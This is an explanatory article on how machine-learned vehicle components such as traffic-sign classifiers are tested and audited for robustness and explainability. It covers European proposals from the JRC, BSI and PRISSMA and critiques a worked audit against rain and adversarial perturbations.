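# Robustness and Explainability Testing of AI Components in Vehicles

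## Which parts of a car use AI, and what does testing them involve?

The AI components of a modern car are the machine-learned parts of its software, such as a traffic-sign classifier or a program that forecasts where a cyclist will be in three seconds. Robustness testing measures whether a component keeps working when its input changes because of rain, a dirty lens or a deliberate attack. Explainability testing examines whether people can state the reasons for the component's output and check them. Both exist because the checks engineers developed for ordinary vehicle software work poorly on software that they train instead of write.

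### From the camera to the brake

When a car approaches a stop sign, for example, a camera records an image, which the car's computer stores as a grid of numbers. One neural network finds the patch of the image that contains the sign, and another classifies the patch by giving each sign type in a fixed list a score. "Stop" should get the highest score. Other software uses that label and the car's position to work out where the car must stop. A controller then converts the planned speed into brake pressure.

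Carmakers build this chain in several ways. *Automated driving as an AI application area*, an overview by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), lists cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) among the sources of data. Some systems process each sensor's data separately, and others merge the data first. The AI component's output may operate the steering, brakes and accelerator directly, or it may first pass through conventional software, which can catch some bad labels, for example by comparing them with a map. The overview gives the example of a stop sign that an attacker has altered so that the AI system reads it as a 100 km/h speed limit. The car may then do the wrong thing even though its camera, planner and brakes all work correctly.

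Reading signs is a small part of the work. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca et al., 2025), by a group led from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), distinguishes at least seven operational layers and estimates how much each depends on AI.

| Layer | Task | Role of learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Finds the car's position and heading on a digital map | Predominant, though older methods involved no learning |
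| Perception | Detects and identifies vehicles, people, signs and road layout | Predominant |
| Prediction | Forecasts the movements of other road users | Predominant |
| Planning | Chooses a path and a speed | Predominant |
| Control | Turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration | Smaller |
| Interaction with people | Communicates with passengers and other road users, and monitors the driver's state | Predominant |
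| System management | Handles faults and records data | Occasional |

A carmaker need not write a separate program for each of these layers. An end-to-end model handles perception, prediction and planning in one network, which takes in sensor data and outputs a path or a steering command. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) discusses an early example that steered directly from raw sensor data, without separate lane detection or path planning. The paper recommends that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, not encourage this approach, because assessors rely on breaking a complex system into stable parts.

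The industry has instead moved toward end-to-end learning, which Fernández Llorca et al. describe as becoming predominant in planning. A September 2026 industry summit covered in Tokyo's trade press was devoted entirely to it. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on that summit, covers Nvidia's presentation of Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model with 34 billion parameters that engineers compress to about 2 billion for use in a car. Nvidia runs the model alongside a conventional software stack. Each proposes a path, and an arbitration layer chooses between them in real time. This gives some protection against a bad path from the learned model, but the arbitration layer then needs testing too, because it could choose the worse path.

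### How much of the driving the system does

How much a misread sign matters depends on how the driving is split between the person and the car. The usual scale for this split comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International and better known as J3016. The scale covers the moment-to-moment work of driving, but not decisions such as where to go.

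| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback when the system cannot continue | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who stands ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
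| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

An advanced driver assistance system (ADAS) works at Levels 1 and 2, where the human driver stays responsible. An automated driving system (ADS) works at Levels 3 to 5 and does all the driving within set conditions, or in all conditions at Level 5. The roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work are its operational design domain (ODD). One of SAE International's examples is a feature for slow motorway traffic in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. Testers use the ODD to decide which conditions to test, so if it includes rain, the perception tests must include rain.

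Cars at several of these levels are on the road or close to it. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes-Benz is introducing a point-to-point ADAS in selected Californian cities in December 2026. Volkswagen has started testing a Level 3 system in Hefei, China, and aims to deliver cars in 2027, according to Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*. Walford also describes, in the December edition, a fully driverless service on the Las Vegas Strip, which fits Level 4 because it works without a driver but only in a certain area. Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, reports that much of the industry's effort now goes into "Level 2+", its term for assistance that mimics Level 3 performance. J3016 has no such level, so these systems are at Level 2 if the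 driver must still watch the road, however well they drive.

The level number also doesn't measure quality. It depends on the roles that the manufacturer's design gives to the person and the system, and SAE International notes that it can't be determined by measuring the car. A Level 4 feature may misread more signs than a Level 2 feature. Levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one vehicle can have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams. Automatic emergency braking falls outside Levels 1 to 5 because it intervenes only briefly, but it may well depend on the same kind of learned perception and need the same tests. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found a gap between the scale and what its users understand and need from it, but concluded that it is hard to propose a clearly better one.

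### Training, and the missing specification

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a sign classifier, engineers collect images and label each with the right answer. A training program runs the images through the network, measures how far the outputs lie from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly so as to shrink the error, over and over. In symbols, for images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average error

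$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

small, where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for an image and $L$ scores its distance from the label. The engineers then run the finished network on a test set, a separate collection of images that played no part in training. The share of these that it classifies correctly is its accuracy.

No one writes down what a stop sign looks like during this procedure. In ordinary software, a programmer turns a requirement into a rule, such as sounding a warning when the car exceeds the limit by 5 km/h, and a reviewer can check the rule against the requirement. A reviewer of the sign classifier has only parameters to inspect, and none of them means much on its own.

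Engineers could not write a complete specification just by being more diligent. Salay and colleagues give the example of recognising a pedestrian. People can state partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and engineers can use these to reject some false detections. But rules only partly capture everyday categories like "pedestrian", and examples have to supply the rest. On this view, engineers use machine learning because they lack a complete specification. Even a stop sign is hard to specify fully, because traffic law fixes its shape and colour but not how it looks under snow, at dusk, or half hidden by a branch.

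A training set covers only a small part of what a car will meet, and dangerous situations are rare in it because they are rare on the road. Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020), in *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, add that machine learning is good at finding correlations in data but gives no strong guarantee that they reflect causes. If most of the stop signs in a training set are at junctions, a network may learn to respond partly to the junction. Salay and colleagues also note that retraining, even on the same data, can produce a network with a quite different internal structure. An assessor may therefore learn little about a retrained network from a safety assessment of the earlier one.

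### Where the V-model breaks

Vehicle developers usually organise their work along the V-model, a V-shaped plan. They start at the top left with what the vehicle must do and refine it step by step into a design for each unit of software. They write the code at the bottom, then work up the right side, testing single units, then the units together, and finally the finished system against the original requirements. Each test checks the work against a description written on the left side.

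A learned component departs from the V model low on the left side. A developer can write "identify pedestrians" as a requirement near the top and trace it to the harm it should prevent. The next step down should be a complete description of the component's behaviour, against which to check the implementation, but a learned component has a training set instead. Salay and colleagues stress that training cannot also serve as the check. A network that fits its training data well is correct on that data almost by construction, but this does not show how it will behave on the road.

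*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) proposes making dataset development a separate stage of the V. In its example of a lane-detection network, developers gather and annotate road images in parallel with training. They can specify which roads, seasons and lighting the images must cover and then verify that they do, which gives an assessor something to inspect. This coverage substitutes for completeness, much as it does when programmers choose test cases for ordinary code. Salay and colleagues doubt that better data alone could reduce errors enough where safety demands are highest. They would add safeguards around the component, such as a second pedestrian detector with a different design and different training data. Disagreement between the two detectors would indicate a possible failure.

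### Accuracy, robustness and explainability

Nobody can check a learned component line by line against a specification, so much of the evidence about it has to come from tests of its behaviour. The most familiar result is benign accuracy, which is accuracy on a test set when nobody is attacking the system. This figure is useful but narrow. Fernández Llorca et al. note that performance can fall even without an attacker when the road differs from the recorded scenes, for example because the weather is unfamiliar or another car does something unexpected. Even a sound estimate of the error rate describes a population of images, so it cannot be used to predict which particular sign a car will misread.

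Robustness is the degree to which a component keeps giving acceptable outputs when its inputs change in specified ways. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 990 of 1,000 clear test images, but only 700 of the same images after a tester adds simulated fog. Its benign accuracy, measured on the clear images, is 99 per cent, but it is not very robust to that fog. The same classifier might still be robust to blur, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the type and size of the change. The outputs must also be acceptable, because a classifier that answers "stop" to every image is stable but useless.

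Explainability is the degree to which the reasons for an output can be stated in terms a person can check. For the stop sign, such a reason might be that the classifier relied on the red octagon and not on the junction behind it. A component can be accurate without being explainable, and a wrong output can have a clear explanation, but accuracy and explainability help each other in practice. Hamon and colleagues regard explainability as important for judging a model's reliability. For example, a tester who knows that a classifier relies on the junction knows to try a stop sign on an open road.

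### Testing the part and testing the car

In a component test, the tester takes one AI component out of the car and feeds it inputs, often many thousands. Such tests cost little to repeat, and when an output is wrong, the tester knows which component produced it. However, the tests cannot show how much the error matters. A car may misread a sign in one video frame and read it correctly in the next ten, with no effect on its braking. But a small error in a pedestrian's estimated position may lead the planner to choose a path that passes too close.

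A vehicle test covers the whole chain, including the brakes. On a test track, dummy cars, cyclists and pedestrians ride on low robotic platforms, and instruments record the vehicle's position to within about a centimetre. The tester might then calculate how much an emergency braking system slowed the vehicle before impact. Fernández Llorca et al. see the dummies' standard design as a weakness, because a manufacturer could tune a system to react to them, and the system might not react as well to real pedestrians in varied clothing. Testers can also stage only a limited number of situations on a track, and it is not obvious which ones to choose. *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon et al., 2023) reports workshop experts' view that the situations an automated vehicle fails to handle can be very different from those a human driver fails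 to handle.

A crash in Taiwan in 2020 shows why testers need to examine both the individual components and the whole car. A car with Level 2 automation drove into an overturned lorry on a motorway. The Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022) cites preliminary studies suggesting that the cameras may have mistaken the lorry's white roof for an overexposed part of the scene, and that the radar's resolution may have been too low to place the lorry in the car's lane. The driver may have relied too heavily on the system to take back control in time. A component test with images of overturned lorries might have exposed such a camera error, but only a test of the whole car with a person in it could show whether the radar or the driver would compensate for it. The JRC therefore asks for reliability in each subcomponent and in the system as a whole.

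End-to-end models make the division harder to keep, because they have no separate sign classifier for the tester to isolate. Even without such models, how to fit component tests into vehicle tests is an open research problem, as Kriston and colleagues report, and current vehicle tests treat the car largely as a black box. A car that stops at the sign on the track passes, whether it recognised the sign or reacted to some feature of the track that no public road shares. The tester still has to find out whether the component works when conditions change and whether it succeeded for the right reason.

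## How do European research and security bodies propose to audit vehicle AI?

An auditor checks a system against stated requirements and records the findings. Audits are routine in the car industry, but their requirements date from a time when programmers wrote every rule in a car's software. Since 2020, several European public bodies have tried to work out what auditors should require of software trained on data, and how to check it.

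The JRC, the European Commission's science service, has described what a security audit of a car's AI components should contain. Germany's BSI worked with the association of the country's TÜV testing companies and the Berlin research institute Fraunhofer HHI to build a chart showing which audits are feasible. In France, the PRISSMA research consortium wrote test and audit requirements for driverless shuttles and similar services. BSI also paid for a worked example, in which it audited a traffic-sign classifier with the parts supplier ZF and the testing laboratory TÜViT.

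| Proposal | What it covers | Who carries it out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JRC security audit (2025) | AI components, alone and within the vehicle | An independent third party with confidential access to the model | A report of the attacks tried and the accuracies measured, with no set pass mark |
| Certification readiness matrix (2022) | The audit methods themselves | Its authors, drawing on workshop talks | A score from 0 to 10 for each property in each phase of a system's life |
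| PRISSMA (2021–2024) | A whole Level 4 transport service, including roadside equipment | The type-approval authority and specialist approved bodies | A review of each safety case before the service opens |
| ZF, BSI and TÜViT audit (2023) | One AI component, with some requirements for the system around it | In the published example, the project team | Pass or fail for each requirement |

### The JRC: from policy to an audit procedure

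The JRC began with AI in general. In a 2020 report, Hamon and colleagues suggested that organisations assess an AI system's effects on society in advance, modelled on the impact assessments in EU data-protection law. They wanted methods for judging robustness that fit the context of use, and a record of known vulnerabilities and available remedies. For sensitive systems, they favoured explainability by design, where developers make the system explainable from the start. These recommendations were directions for policy makers and lacked the detail an engineer would need to audit a vehicle component such as a braking system.

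In 2021 JRC staff published one report on the cybersecurity of AI in vehicles and another on its trustworthiness, and in March 2022 they held a two-day online workshop of 14 talks on how to test such AI. Kriston and colleagues started from the assessment that nobody had yet developed a scientifically sound way to audit the decisions AI makes while driving, especially in dangerous situations. Their 2023 report on the workshop names several gaps.

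One gap is the lack of an agreed vocabulary for explaining why a vehicle acted as it did. A developer, a regulator and a crash investigator may all ask why a car braked, but they need different kinds of answer, and no common list defines which answers are acceptable. Kriston and colleagues also called for a certification readiness matrix for each type of attack and for natural disturbances. They found no models of how different groups of road users behave, and too little data to say whether automated vehicles are equally safe for everyone. They also found that standard test dummies lack the features of different social groups. They said auditors should examine the training data as well as run physical tests.

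The journal study by Fernández Llorca et al., published in July 2025, covers the security part of this list in the most detail. The audit required depends on the threat. For inputs that an attacker alters while the system is running, the auditor first measures accuracy on unaltered inputs, then adds attacks. For backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted through the training data, the study recommends checking every production model, because a model with a backdoor performs well until the trigger appears. An audit for leaks of personal data is necessary wherever users' privacy is at stake. Model theft mainly hurts the model's owner, so the owner can decide whether to audit for it.

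Three audit criteria apply across these threats: the auditor should validate the model's design, test its robustness within the system, and test whether its defences work within the system. Validating the design is partly desk work, in which the auditor checks how the developers used their data, which defences they chose, and why. If a defence comes with a mathematical guarantee, the auditor must also check that the guarantee fits the application. For example, a proof that a sign classifier tolerates tiny changes to every pixel may be correct without showing that the classifier tolerates stickers on a sign.

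The other two criteria call for experiments. Fernández Llorca et al. point out that many published defences stop particular attacks but give a false sense of security about others, so defences need their own tests. The study includes this criterion partly for completeness in the case of altered inputs, because real attacks of that kind are scarce, but describes it as already relevant for backdoors.

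### Why the auditor should see inside the model

Fernández Llorca et al. want to give the auditor white-box access to a car's AI, which includes the model's internal parameters, although a real attacker would probably have only black-box access because carmakers keep their models secret. They want the audit to cover the worst case, and an attacker who knows the parameters can usually find more damaging inputs than one who has to guess. The parameters can also leak, and if secrecy is the only protection, a single breach removes it from every car with that model.

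White-box access requires a manufacturer to hand over some of its most valuable property. The study therefore assigns the audit to a trustworthy, independent third party that receives the model in confidence. Even with this access, a white-box attack that the auditor has not adapted to the model may fail for technical reasons, making the model look more robust than it is.

A more basic objection, which the study largely concedes, is that nobody has a realistic picture of what attackers will try against cars. Academics have published many attacks, but there are few real incidents. Accuracy under a white-box attack therefore measures how badly things can go, not how likely harm is on the road. The auditor also has to choose a norm, the measure of how much an attacker may change the input, and there is no scientific consensus on which norm suits autonomous cars. The $L_0$ norm counts how many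 values change, so it suits graffiti that covers a small area. The $L_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single value, so it suits faint changes spread over the whole image. A model may be robust under one norm but not under the other.

To let readers judge these choices, Fernández Llorca et al. ask that the audit report include the reasons for choosing each attack, its parameters and norm, the accuracy with and without the attack, the vehicle components involved, and the results of basic sanity checks. A larger perturbation budget should make the attack succeed more often, and a very large one should reduce accuracy to chance. If accuracy stays high even then, the most likely explanation is a faulty attack. Comparable guidelines do not yet exist for backdoors and privacy leaks.

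Auditors would repeat the work after each significant update to the model, or when attack techniques advance. They would also keep the tests secret to stop developers from tuning their models to pass. Euro NCAP, the consumer crash-rating programme, by contrast announces its procedures in advance so that manufacturers can design for them. A manufacturer that fails a secret test will reasonably want to see it. Secrecy may also protect the audit less than it appears to, because developers can download the same software toolkits as auditors. The largest in the study's survey offered 41 attacks with altered inputs at the end of 2023.

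### Which audits are possible at all

The certification readiness matrix deals with the earlier question of whether auditors have methods good enough to justify a verdict. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus et al., 2022) presented it after a workshop in October 2021. Two JRC researchers co-wrote the paper with people from BSI, the TÜV companies, Fraunhofer HHI and several other organisations.

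The matrix has rows for the phases of an AI system's life and for its place in an organisation and in the physical world. The columns are security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability and explainability, traceability, and risk management. Each cell gets a score from 0 (no audit is possible) to 10 (a full audit is possible). The scores rate audit methods, so a 2 for robustness would mean that auditors have weak tools for testing it, even if the car they are auditing is very robust.

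Berghoff and colleagues found that traceability and risk management, and to some extent performance, are the easiest properties to audit because auditors can adapt methods from ordinary software. They found security, safety, robustness and interpretability, which matter most when a network has to read a sign in the rain, the hardest to audit, and thought breakthroughs that would make full audits possible were unlikely in the near future.

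The individual scores deserve less weight than this ordering. By their own account, the authors scored the cells by intuition and experience. They also filled each cell with the best score from any of the workshop's ten talks, which covered medicine, biometrics and cars. If a method for face recognition earned a 7 and the equivalent for vehicles a 2, the combined matrix would show a 7. That makes sense for a chart of what is possible in principle, but a carmaker could easily overestimate what is possible for vehicles.

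Berghoff and colleagues planned to replace intuition with systematic scoring rules within a year. At a conference of the EU's cybersecurity agency in June 2023, BSI (2023) presented a matrix with added dimensions, including one for the conditions of a particular use, which would at least distinguish a car from a face scanner. The slides still described the methods and tools for auditing AI as missing or not yet practical enough.

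### PRISSMA: auditing the whole service

The French project, which ran from April 2021 to April 2024, set a much wider scope for the audit. A driverless shuttle may rely on a roadside camera to see round a corner, or on a supervisor in a control room, so auditing the vehicle alone would miss part of the system. The project's final report on the subject, *Tests and Audit Requirements* by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, therefore treats the vehicle as one system among several.

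The proposed audits build on a procedure that French law already sets out. The vehicle first needs type approval. The designer of the technical system must then demonstrate that the system is safe for a general type of route. Next, the service organiser writes a preliminary safety case for the actual route, with a programme of tests, and finally a full safety case with the results. Every step after type approval is reviewed by approved bodies, each qualified in one or more of seven fields, such as cybersecurity or the functional safety of embedded systems. The organiser can open the service only if their reviews are positive.

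Under this procedure, if the type-approval authority has already reviewed an AI component in the vehicle, the functional-safety body takes that evaluation into account and concentrates on whether the component's safety requirements fit the rest of the system. Otherwise, the body has to assess the whole safety demonstration, including whether it is complete. AI in roadside equipment falls outside vehicle type approval, so the approved bodies review it in the later stages. A different body checks the requirements that one part of the system passes to another. For example, if the shuttle's perception is safe only when the operator trims the hedges at a junction, someone has to make sure that the maintenance plan includes trimming them.

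Régnier and colleagues note that the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles sets performance requirements under twelve headings, none of which refers to an AI component. They propose requiring the system to supply, during tests, elements that explain its automatic decisions. Testers would keep these for a period that depends on how critical the function is. Developers would also keep a trace during design, so that investigators could consult it after an accident. Such records are useful only if the explanations are faithful, so someone also has to check their faithfulness.

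PRISSMA's test protocol combines simulation, track tests, open-road tests, document audits and monitoring in service, and testers must justify any requirement they leave out. They derive scenarios from the operational design domain (ODD) and look for gaps in coverage. In one method, a program generates all the scenarios that fit a formal model of a situation. A driving simulator feeds these to a perception component, and the testers check the recorded behaviour against formal properties and estimate the component's reliability. Other methods search for the border between conditions where a system succeeds and those where it fails.

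The project's trials show that practical limits can easily shape such a plan. The list of manoeuvres for the Paris2Connect trial puts roundabouts outside the ODD because the test track had none, and it omits slip roads for the same reason. This is harmless in a trial as long as nobody later treats the result as evidence about a route with a roundabout.

### Fifty requirements and a traffic-sign classifier

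BSI's AIMobilityAuditPrep project, on which it worked with ZF's engineers and TÜViT, started from the component. At the project's launch, Hammerschmidt reported in *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars* that the findings should eventually lead to a modular technical guideline. When BSI published the results in December 2022, its *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) described the aim as general requirements, test methods and tools for AI-specific risks, limited to certain aspects of cars.

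The fullest account of an audit under this scheme is *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, a 2023 conference paper by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues. The team selected the parts of existing safety and security standards that mattered for AI and reworded them. For instance, the functional-safety standard ISO 26262 recommends comparing the model of a system with the finished system. For a neural network, the team turned this into a requirement that someone explain the network's decisions. The resulting 50 requirements cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation, but leave out fairness and privacy.

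They graded each requirement by the four automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) of ISO 26262, which run from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The level depends on how often people are exposed to a hazard, how well they can control it and how badly it could injure them. A requirement may be "highly recommended" at level D and carry a weaker mark at level A, so an auditor can select requirements to suit the risk of the function. But the three requirements in the paper's example are highly recommended at all four levels, so the example doesn't show the grading making a difference.

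The team compared ten driving functions before picking one to audit. They dropped route planning, driver monitoring and behaviour prediction, mainly because direct attacks on them seemed unrealistic. They dropped collision avoidance because it typically needs large models and has fewer suitable datasets. They chose a traffic-sign assistant, which shows signs to the driver and doesn't control the car. They rated its safety relevance as low, its data as plentiful and its tests as simple. This was a sensible place to start, but the demonstration covers one of the easier functions to audit.

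For the test, they trained ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network with 18 layers, on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of images covering 43 types of sign. They did not use augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the images to the training data. The images were already cropped to the sign, so the test did not include the separate detector that a real car would need. They assumed level A because another system might one day use the assistant's output to adjust the car's speed.

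For each requirement the team chose any necessary parameters and justified them, described the procedure, and gave a verdict.

| Requirement | What the team did | Condition for a pass | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7: performance within the allowed worst-case error | Added simulated heavy rain to 2,580 images | Accuracy above 90% | About 79% | Fail |
| 7, with an attack as the worst case | Ran a PGD attack with a budget of 0.3 | Accuracy above 90% | About 21% | Fail |
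| 30: independent training, test and evaluation data | Consulted documentation, code and data | The datasets are independent | Three separate datasets | Pass |
| 33: explained decisions | Inspected Grad-CAM maps of 60 images per class | Decisions depend on the sign's figure, colour or shape | The strongest influence lay at the centre | Pass |

### Was 90 per cent the right pass mark?

Alagarswamy and colleagues chose the 90 per cent figure themselves, as an illustration. They justified it briefly, saying that heavy rain is common in Germany and that an assistance system with 90 per cent accuracy would still be reliable enough. In a real audit, they would have experts in the field justify the figure and adapt it to the ODD, the other safeguards and the level of automation.

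With another pass mark the verdict could change, since 79 per cent would have passed at 75. Chance is not a likely explanation for the shortfall. With 2,580 images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.79\times 0.21}{2580}}\approx 0.008,$$

so sampling alone would shift the result by only about 1.6 percentage points either way, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, if the images are independent. It is harder to say how much of the shortfall was due to rain. Alagarswamy and colleagues don't report the network's accuracy on the same images without rain, a figure that Fernández Llorca et al. would require in an audit report.

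An average also doesn't show which signs the network gets wrong. The total of 2,580 is exactly 60 for each of the 43 types of sign. If the team sampled that way, a network that misread every stop sign and got everything else right would score 2,520 out of 2,580, or 97.7 per cent, and pass comfortably. A safer criterion would set a minimum score for each type of sign, or weight errors by the harm they could cause.

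### One rain filter as the worst case

The team simulated the rain with an image-editing library, using one heavy-rain transformation. They say that experts would have to judge whether the strength and structure of the drops are representative. Real rain also wets the road, fogs the windscreen and makes it harder for the detector to find the sign, and a test on cropped pictures doesn't cover these effects.

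Even a perfect simulation of one downpour would not be a worst case. Let $C$ be the set of conditions in the ODD and $a(c)$ the network's accuracy in condition $c$. The worst-case accuracy is the lowest value of $a(c)$ over the whole set, so it cannot be higher than the accuracy in any single condition that belongs to the set:

$$\min_{c\in C} a(c)\;\le\; a(\text{heavy rain}).$$

If the simulated rain is realistic, 79 per cent is enough to fail the network, because its worst case can only be the same or lower. A pass would have meant much less, since a network that scores 93 per cent in this rain might drop to 60 per cent in low sun. The auditor would have to search the set of conditions before calling any result the worst case. BSI had already compared conditions more broadly in a 2020 case study of sign recognition.

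### How large is a budget of 0.3?

For their second version of the worst case, the team used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that alters each image step by step to increase the network's error on it. The results were far worse than with the rain filter, partly because the filter isn't designed to cause errors.

The paper states neither the norm nor the pixel scale for its budget of 0.3, so the size of the allowed change is unclear. Cameras usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, which programmers often rescale to run from 0 to 1. If 0.3 is an $L_\infty$ budget on the rescaled range, each value may change by up to 0.3 × 255, or about 77 steps. That could turn a mid-grey pixel dark grey or light grey, which a person would easily notice. Researchers who attack classifiers of small colour photographs commonly allow about 8 steps.

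Other readings of the 0.3 budget make the attack much milder. If the programmers first divided the pixel values by their typical spread, as many do, 0.3 might correspond to roughly 20 steps. If the budget is an $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, it covers the whole image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so dividing the budget evenly would allow each value to change by $0.3/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.005$, or a little over one step, which nobody would see.

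Guessing among 43 types of sign would be right about 2.3 per cent of the time. By the sanity check that Fernández Llorca et al. recommend, a change of 77 steps should bring an undefended network down to about that level. The reported accuracy was 21 per cent, so the budget was probably smaller than it looks, or the attack was weaker than it could have been. The network fails on any of these readings, but its score can't be compared with another network's until the auditor supplies the norm and the scale.

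PGD changes the digital image inside the computer. Alagarswamy and colleagues consider physical attacks, such as changes to the sign itself, a larger threat and more important to test.

### What the two passes rest on

The team relied on documentary evidence that the developers had divided the images into three sets before training, and concluded that the sets were independent and followed the same distribution. However, separate files can still be near-copies of each other. GTSRB's images come from video, with about thirty frames of each physical sign, so a random split of the files would put almost identical pictures in the training and test sets. Alagarswamy and colleagues warn against this and say that frames from one scene must not end up in different sets. When they report the conclusion, they don't say whether the split kept each sign's frames together, which is the detail an auditor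 would most want to see.

For the explanation requirement, the team first stated that a good decision should depend on the figure on the sign, its colour, its shape, or some combination of these. They then used Grad-CAM to produce saliency maps marking the image regions that most influenced the network. They inspected 60 maps for each type of sign, found the strongest influence at the centre of the image, and judged that the network met the requirement.

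In GTSRB, however, the sign is always at the centre because the images are cropped around signs. A map with a bright centre is therefore equally consistent with a network that uses the figure on the sign, one that uses only the colour, and one that responds mostly to the middle of any picture. The maps are evidence against one fault, heavy reliance on the background at the edges, but a tight crop contains little background.

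A more telling test would be to move the sign towards a corner and check whether the bright region follows it. The tester could also change the figure on the sign, keeping the shape and colour, and see whether the network's answer changes. Explanations are most useful where the network has made a mistake, so the roughly 540 images it misread in the rain would also be worth examining.

The example also sets no limit on how many maps may look wrong or how much influence the background may have. The paper classes this requirement as one to be tested by both measurement and documents, but the verdict in the example relies on people looking at pictures. Alagarswamy and colleagues mention that the share of background could be checked automatically in practice. With a fixed limit, two auditors would at least be likely to reach the same verdict.

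### From the example to a guideline

Alagarswamy and colleagues acknowledge that they had tried only three of their 50 requirements, in simulation, on a classifier without its detector. They wanted to apply the rest, use real hardware and test facilities, and eventually audit industry systems in operation. Their work also did not test an auditor's independence, because the team had trained the network it audited. It never had to obtain a secret model from a manufacturer or defend a failing verdict against the manufacturer's objections.

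The follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, aimed to bring such checks into practice, according to B2B Cyber Security. In January 2025 BSI sent GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, its guideline for cars, *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025). The team in the worked audit had skipped the derivation step and simply picked 90 per cent. The agenda in GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists the guideline under an item for exchanging views on AI in vehicles, so it was for discussion and not binding. The same item includes a paper on certifying transport systems that contain "artificial intelligence bricks", which is also PRISSMA's term for AI components.

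BSI's more recent work on auditing AI extends beyond cars. In July 2026 it opened a consultation on A5, a draft set of criteria for trustworthy AI. According to *A5*, a notice from the audit firm usd, the first criteria form a base module independent of any technology or application, and the method follows an international standard for assurance audits. An auditor could apply these criteria to a carmaker, but would still need to decide how accurate a vehicle's AI must be in heavy rain.

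Another route is to certify the component as a security product. *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (Wallace Ruiz, 2026), a June slide presentation by a speaker from the testing company DEKRA, proposes using SESIP, an existing scheme for evaluating the security of connected devices. Evaluators would examine the model, its interfaces and its update mechanism, and carmakers could use the certified component as a building block. This suits suppliers, who sell the same part to several manufacturers. It would need a rule for retraining, though, because a certificate for one version of a network may not be valid for the next.

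TÜV Rheinland's *Themenvorschläge des TÜV Verbands zur KI-Regulierung beim automatisierten Fahren bei der Typprüfung* (2024), entered in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that neutral third-party testing should continue as the EU adapts its vehicle rules to the AI Act. The TÜV association's members sell such tests, so they have a commercial interest in this position. But the JRC study, whose authors have no such interest, reached a similar conclusion based on the need for white-box access.

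## How is perception tested against weather, noise and damage?

To test how a perception component handles bad weather or a worn camera, engineers alter labelled images in ways that should not change the correct answer, such as adding noise, tilting the picture by ten degrees or drawing fog over it. They then run the network on the altered copies and count how often it gets the answer wrong. A stop sign in fog is still a stop sign, so every copy keeps the original label and one labelled photograph can supply hundreds of test images.

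Testers have to choose the changes carefully. A mirrored "turn left" sign means "turn right", so they can't mirror every sign and keep the old labels. If fog is thick enough to hide a pedestrian completely, a missed detection shows a limit of cameras in general and very little about the network.

### The robustness score

BSI's early case study of sign recognition, which it carried out with the Zurich company LatticeFlow, used a strict way of counting. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, define the robustness score as the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under every tested version of a change. If $C$ is the set of images that the network classifies correctly before any change, and $T$ is the set of versions, such as all rotations up to 15 degrees, then

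$$R=\frac{\text{number of images in } C \text{ that stay correct under every } t\in T}{\text{number of images in } C}.$$

Suppose a network labels 990 of 1,000 images correctly, and the tester rotates each of the 990 to thirty different angles. If the network labels 850 of them correctly at all thirty angles, its robustness score is 850/990, or about 86 per cent. The other 140 count as failures even if the network mislabels each at only one angle. If so, it still labels 99.5 per cent of the rotated copies correctly. The robustness score can therefore be far lower than the average accuracy on the same copies.

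The strictness makes sense for a car, which may encounter a sign at any angle. But trying more angles can only lower the score, so two scores are comparable only if the testers used the same ranges and searched them equally thoroughly. The score also leaves out images that the network misclassified before they were altered, so testers should report it together with the benign accuracy.

### Two sign classifiers under test

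Berghoff and colleagues trained two networks on GTSRB, the public collection of German traffic signs that the later heavy-rain audit also used. One started from a large network already trained on everyday photographs and reached 99.0 per cent accuracy. The other, a smaller version trained from scratch, reached 97.4 per cent. During training the team randomly cropped the images, rotated them by up to 15 degrees and slightly varied their colours.

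| Change to the image | Pre-trained network (99.0% accurate) | Self-trained network (97.4% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Rotation | 99.5% | 97.6% |
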